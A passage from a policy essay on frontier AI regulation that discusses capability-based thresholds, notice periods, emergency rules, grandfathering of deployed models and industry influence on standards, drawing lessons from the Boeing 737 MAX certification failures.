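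A threshold based on what a model can do needs less revision than one based on computing power. The invented company Cedar escaped the state laws by training more efficiently, but that would not exempt it from a threshold based on whether a model helps novices make biological weapons. Lawmakers could put such a threshold in the law and let an agency replace the tests as they become outdated. To keep the threshold equally strict, testers would run the old and new tests on the same models. If models at the old 50-point threshold average 62 on the new test, the new threshold should be 62. Leaving it at 50 would tighten the rule without a public decision.

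Notice periods should depend on how long a safeguard takes to build. The Digital Omnibus gave providers of generative AI already on the market four extra months to start marking their output as artificial, much less than the extra time for high-risk systems. A regulator could allow three months for a new filter and eighteen for stronger physical security. But with long notice, a developer might rush a dangerous model to market before the change takes effect.

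Emergency amendments can cover dangers that can't wait. Under American workplace safety law, the labor secretary can issue an emergency standard that takes effect immediately if workers face grave danger, but must replace it with a permanent one within six months. An AI agency with a similar power could order every developer to block a newly discovered jailbreak. Unlike the June order against Anthropic, such an order would treat companies with the same weakness alike. Courts could still limit the agency's power. In January 2022, the Supreme Court blocked an emergency workplace rule that required vaccination or testing for COVID-19 at large employers.

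Protecting models that are already on the market gives developers the most certainty. Under the Digital Omnibus, a provider may keep selling a high-risk system that was on the market before the new duties begin, unless its design changes significantly, in which case all the duties apply.

This arrangement suits lifts better than frontier models. Developers often change models that they run on their own servers, for instance by adding a filter. If adding a filter counted as a significant change, developers would have a reason not to do it. A better rule would let developers make safety improvements without losing the protection, and would end the protection after a fixed time or when testers found a severe danger. The government has fewer options for open weights that people have already downloaded.

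### When the industry helps write the rules

Officials need help from developers, who know their models best but also gain from lenient rules. A group that had questioned how open the AI standard-setting process was and whether the committee's experts were diverse enough complained to the European Ombudsman about the Commission's role in it. In the United States, the director of the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publicly backed the INCITS project. Academics and civil society groups may also join the INCITS work, but companies can more easily pay someone to attend meetings for years.

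SB 53 frameworks must show that they align with national and international standards, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. If INCITS publishes a weak standard, a developer could cite it in California even though no legislator had voted on its contents.

Companies can also influence rules by choosing which parts of a proposal to write in detail. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined one frontier developer's proposal for regulation. The developer had specified preemption of other laws far more fully than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the organisations that would assess models, so government would have to work out most of what makes the system function.

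Aviation shows how such arrangements can fail. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor activated MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. In 2020, a House committee investigation described a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who did this work reported undue pressure.

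Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development. An international review commissioned by the FAA found that the agency had received information about the system in fragments, which made it hard for officials to recognise the effects of the changes. An AI developer could create the same problem if it gave a model new tools after outsiders had tested it but before its release.

The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to unexpected nose-down movements without simulating the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. Boeing had assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would respond quickly and correctly, but the crews in the two crashes faced several alarms at once. A bad assumption in a standard can therefore persist because everyone who follows the standard passes.

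Exempting older designs from newer rules added to the weaknesses. Boeing had the MAX certified as a new version of a 1967 aircraft, and the FAA accepted that meeting parts of a newer rule on cockpit alerts would be impractical. After the crashes, Congress set a deadline of December 2022 for certifying aircraft without a modern alerting system. Two versions of the MAX were still waiting for certification when the deadline arrived, and Congress exempted them on the condition that Boeing make other safety improvements.

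The MAX crashes don't prove that company experts should have no role, since American airlines had an excellent safety record in the previous decade, while manufacturers' employees were doing this work. The comparison with AI is also limited because aviation regulators had decades of accident reports to learn from, which AI regulators lack.

In December 2020, Congress passed a law that still lets company experts act on the FAA's behalf but requires the agency to approve them, forbids companies to interfere with their work, and obliges manufacturers to disclose important information about safety-critical systems. An AI law could do the same for staff who test models, and could require developers to report any change they make after the tests.

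Standards bodies could also publish the employers and votes of everyone who works on a standard. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that frontier standards explain the choice of each threshold and state when a company must update its risk management. Written reasons would help outsiders notice when a threshold is no longer justified.

Tests may need an expiry date as well. A mandatory test could lapse after 18 months unless independent testers showed that it still distinguished dangerous models from harmless ones. If a law had required the DNA design test that Anthropic plans to drop, every developer might still have to run it. Under an expiry rule, developers wouldn't know exactly which tests they would face in two years, but they would know which danger the tests had to measure and when the next decision was due.
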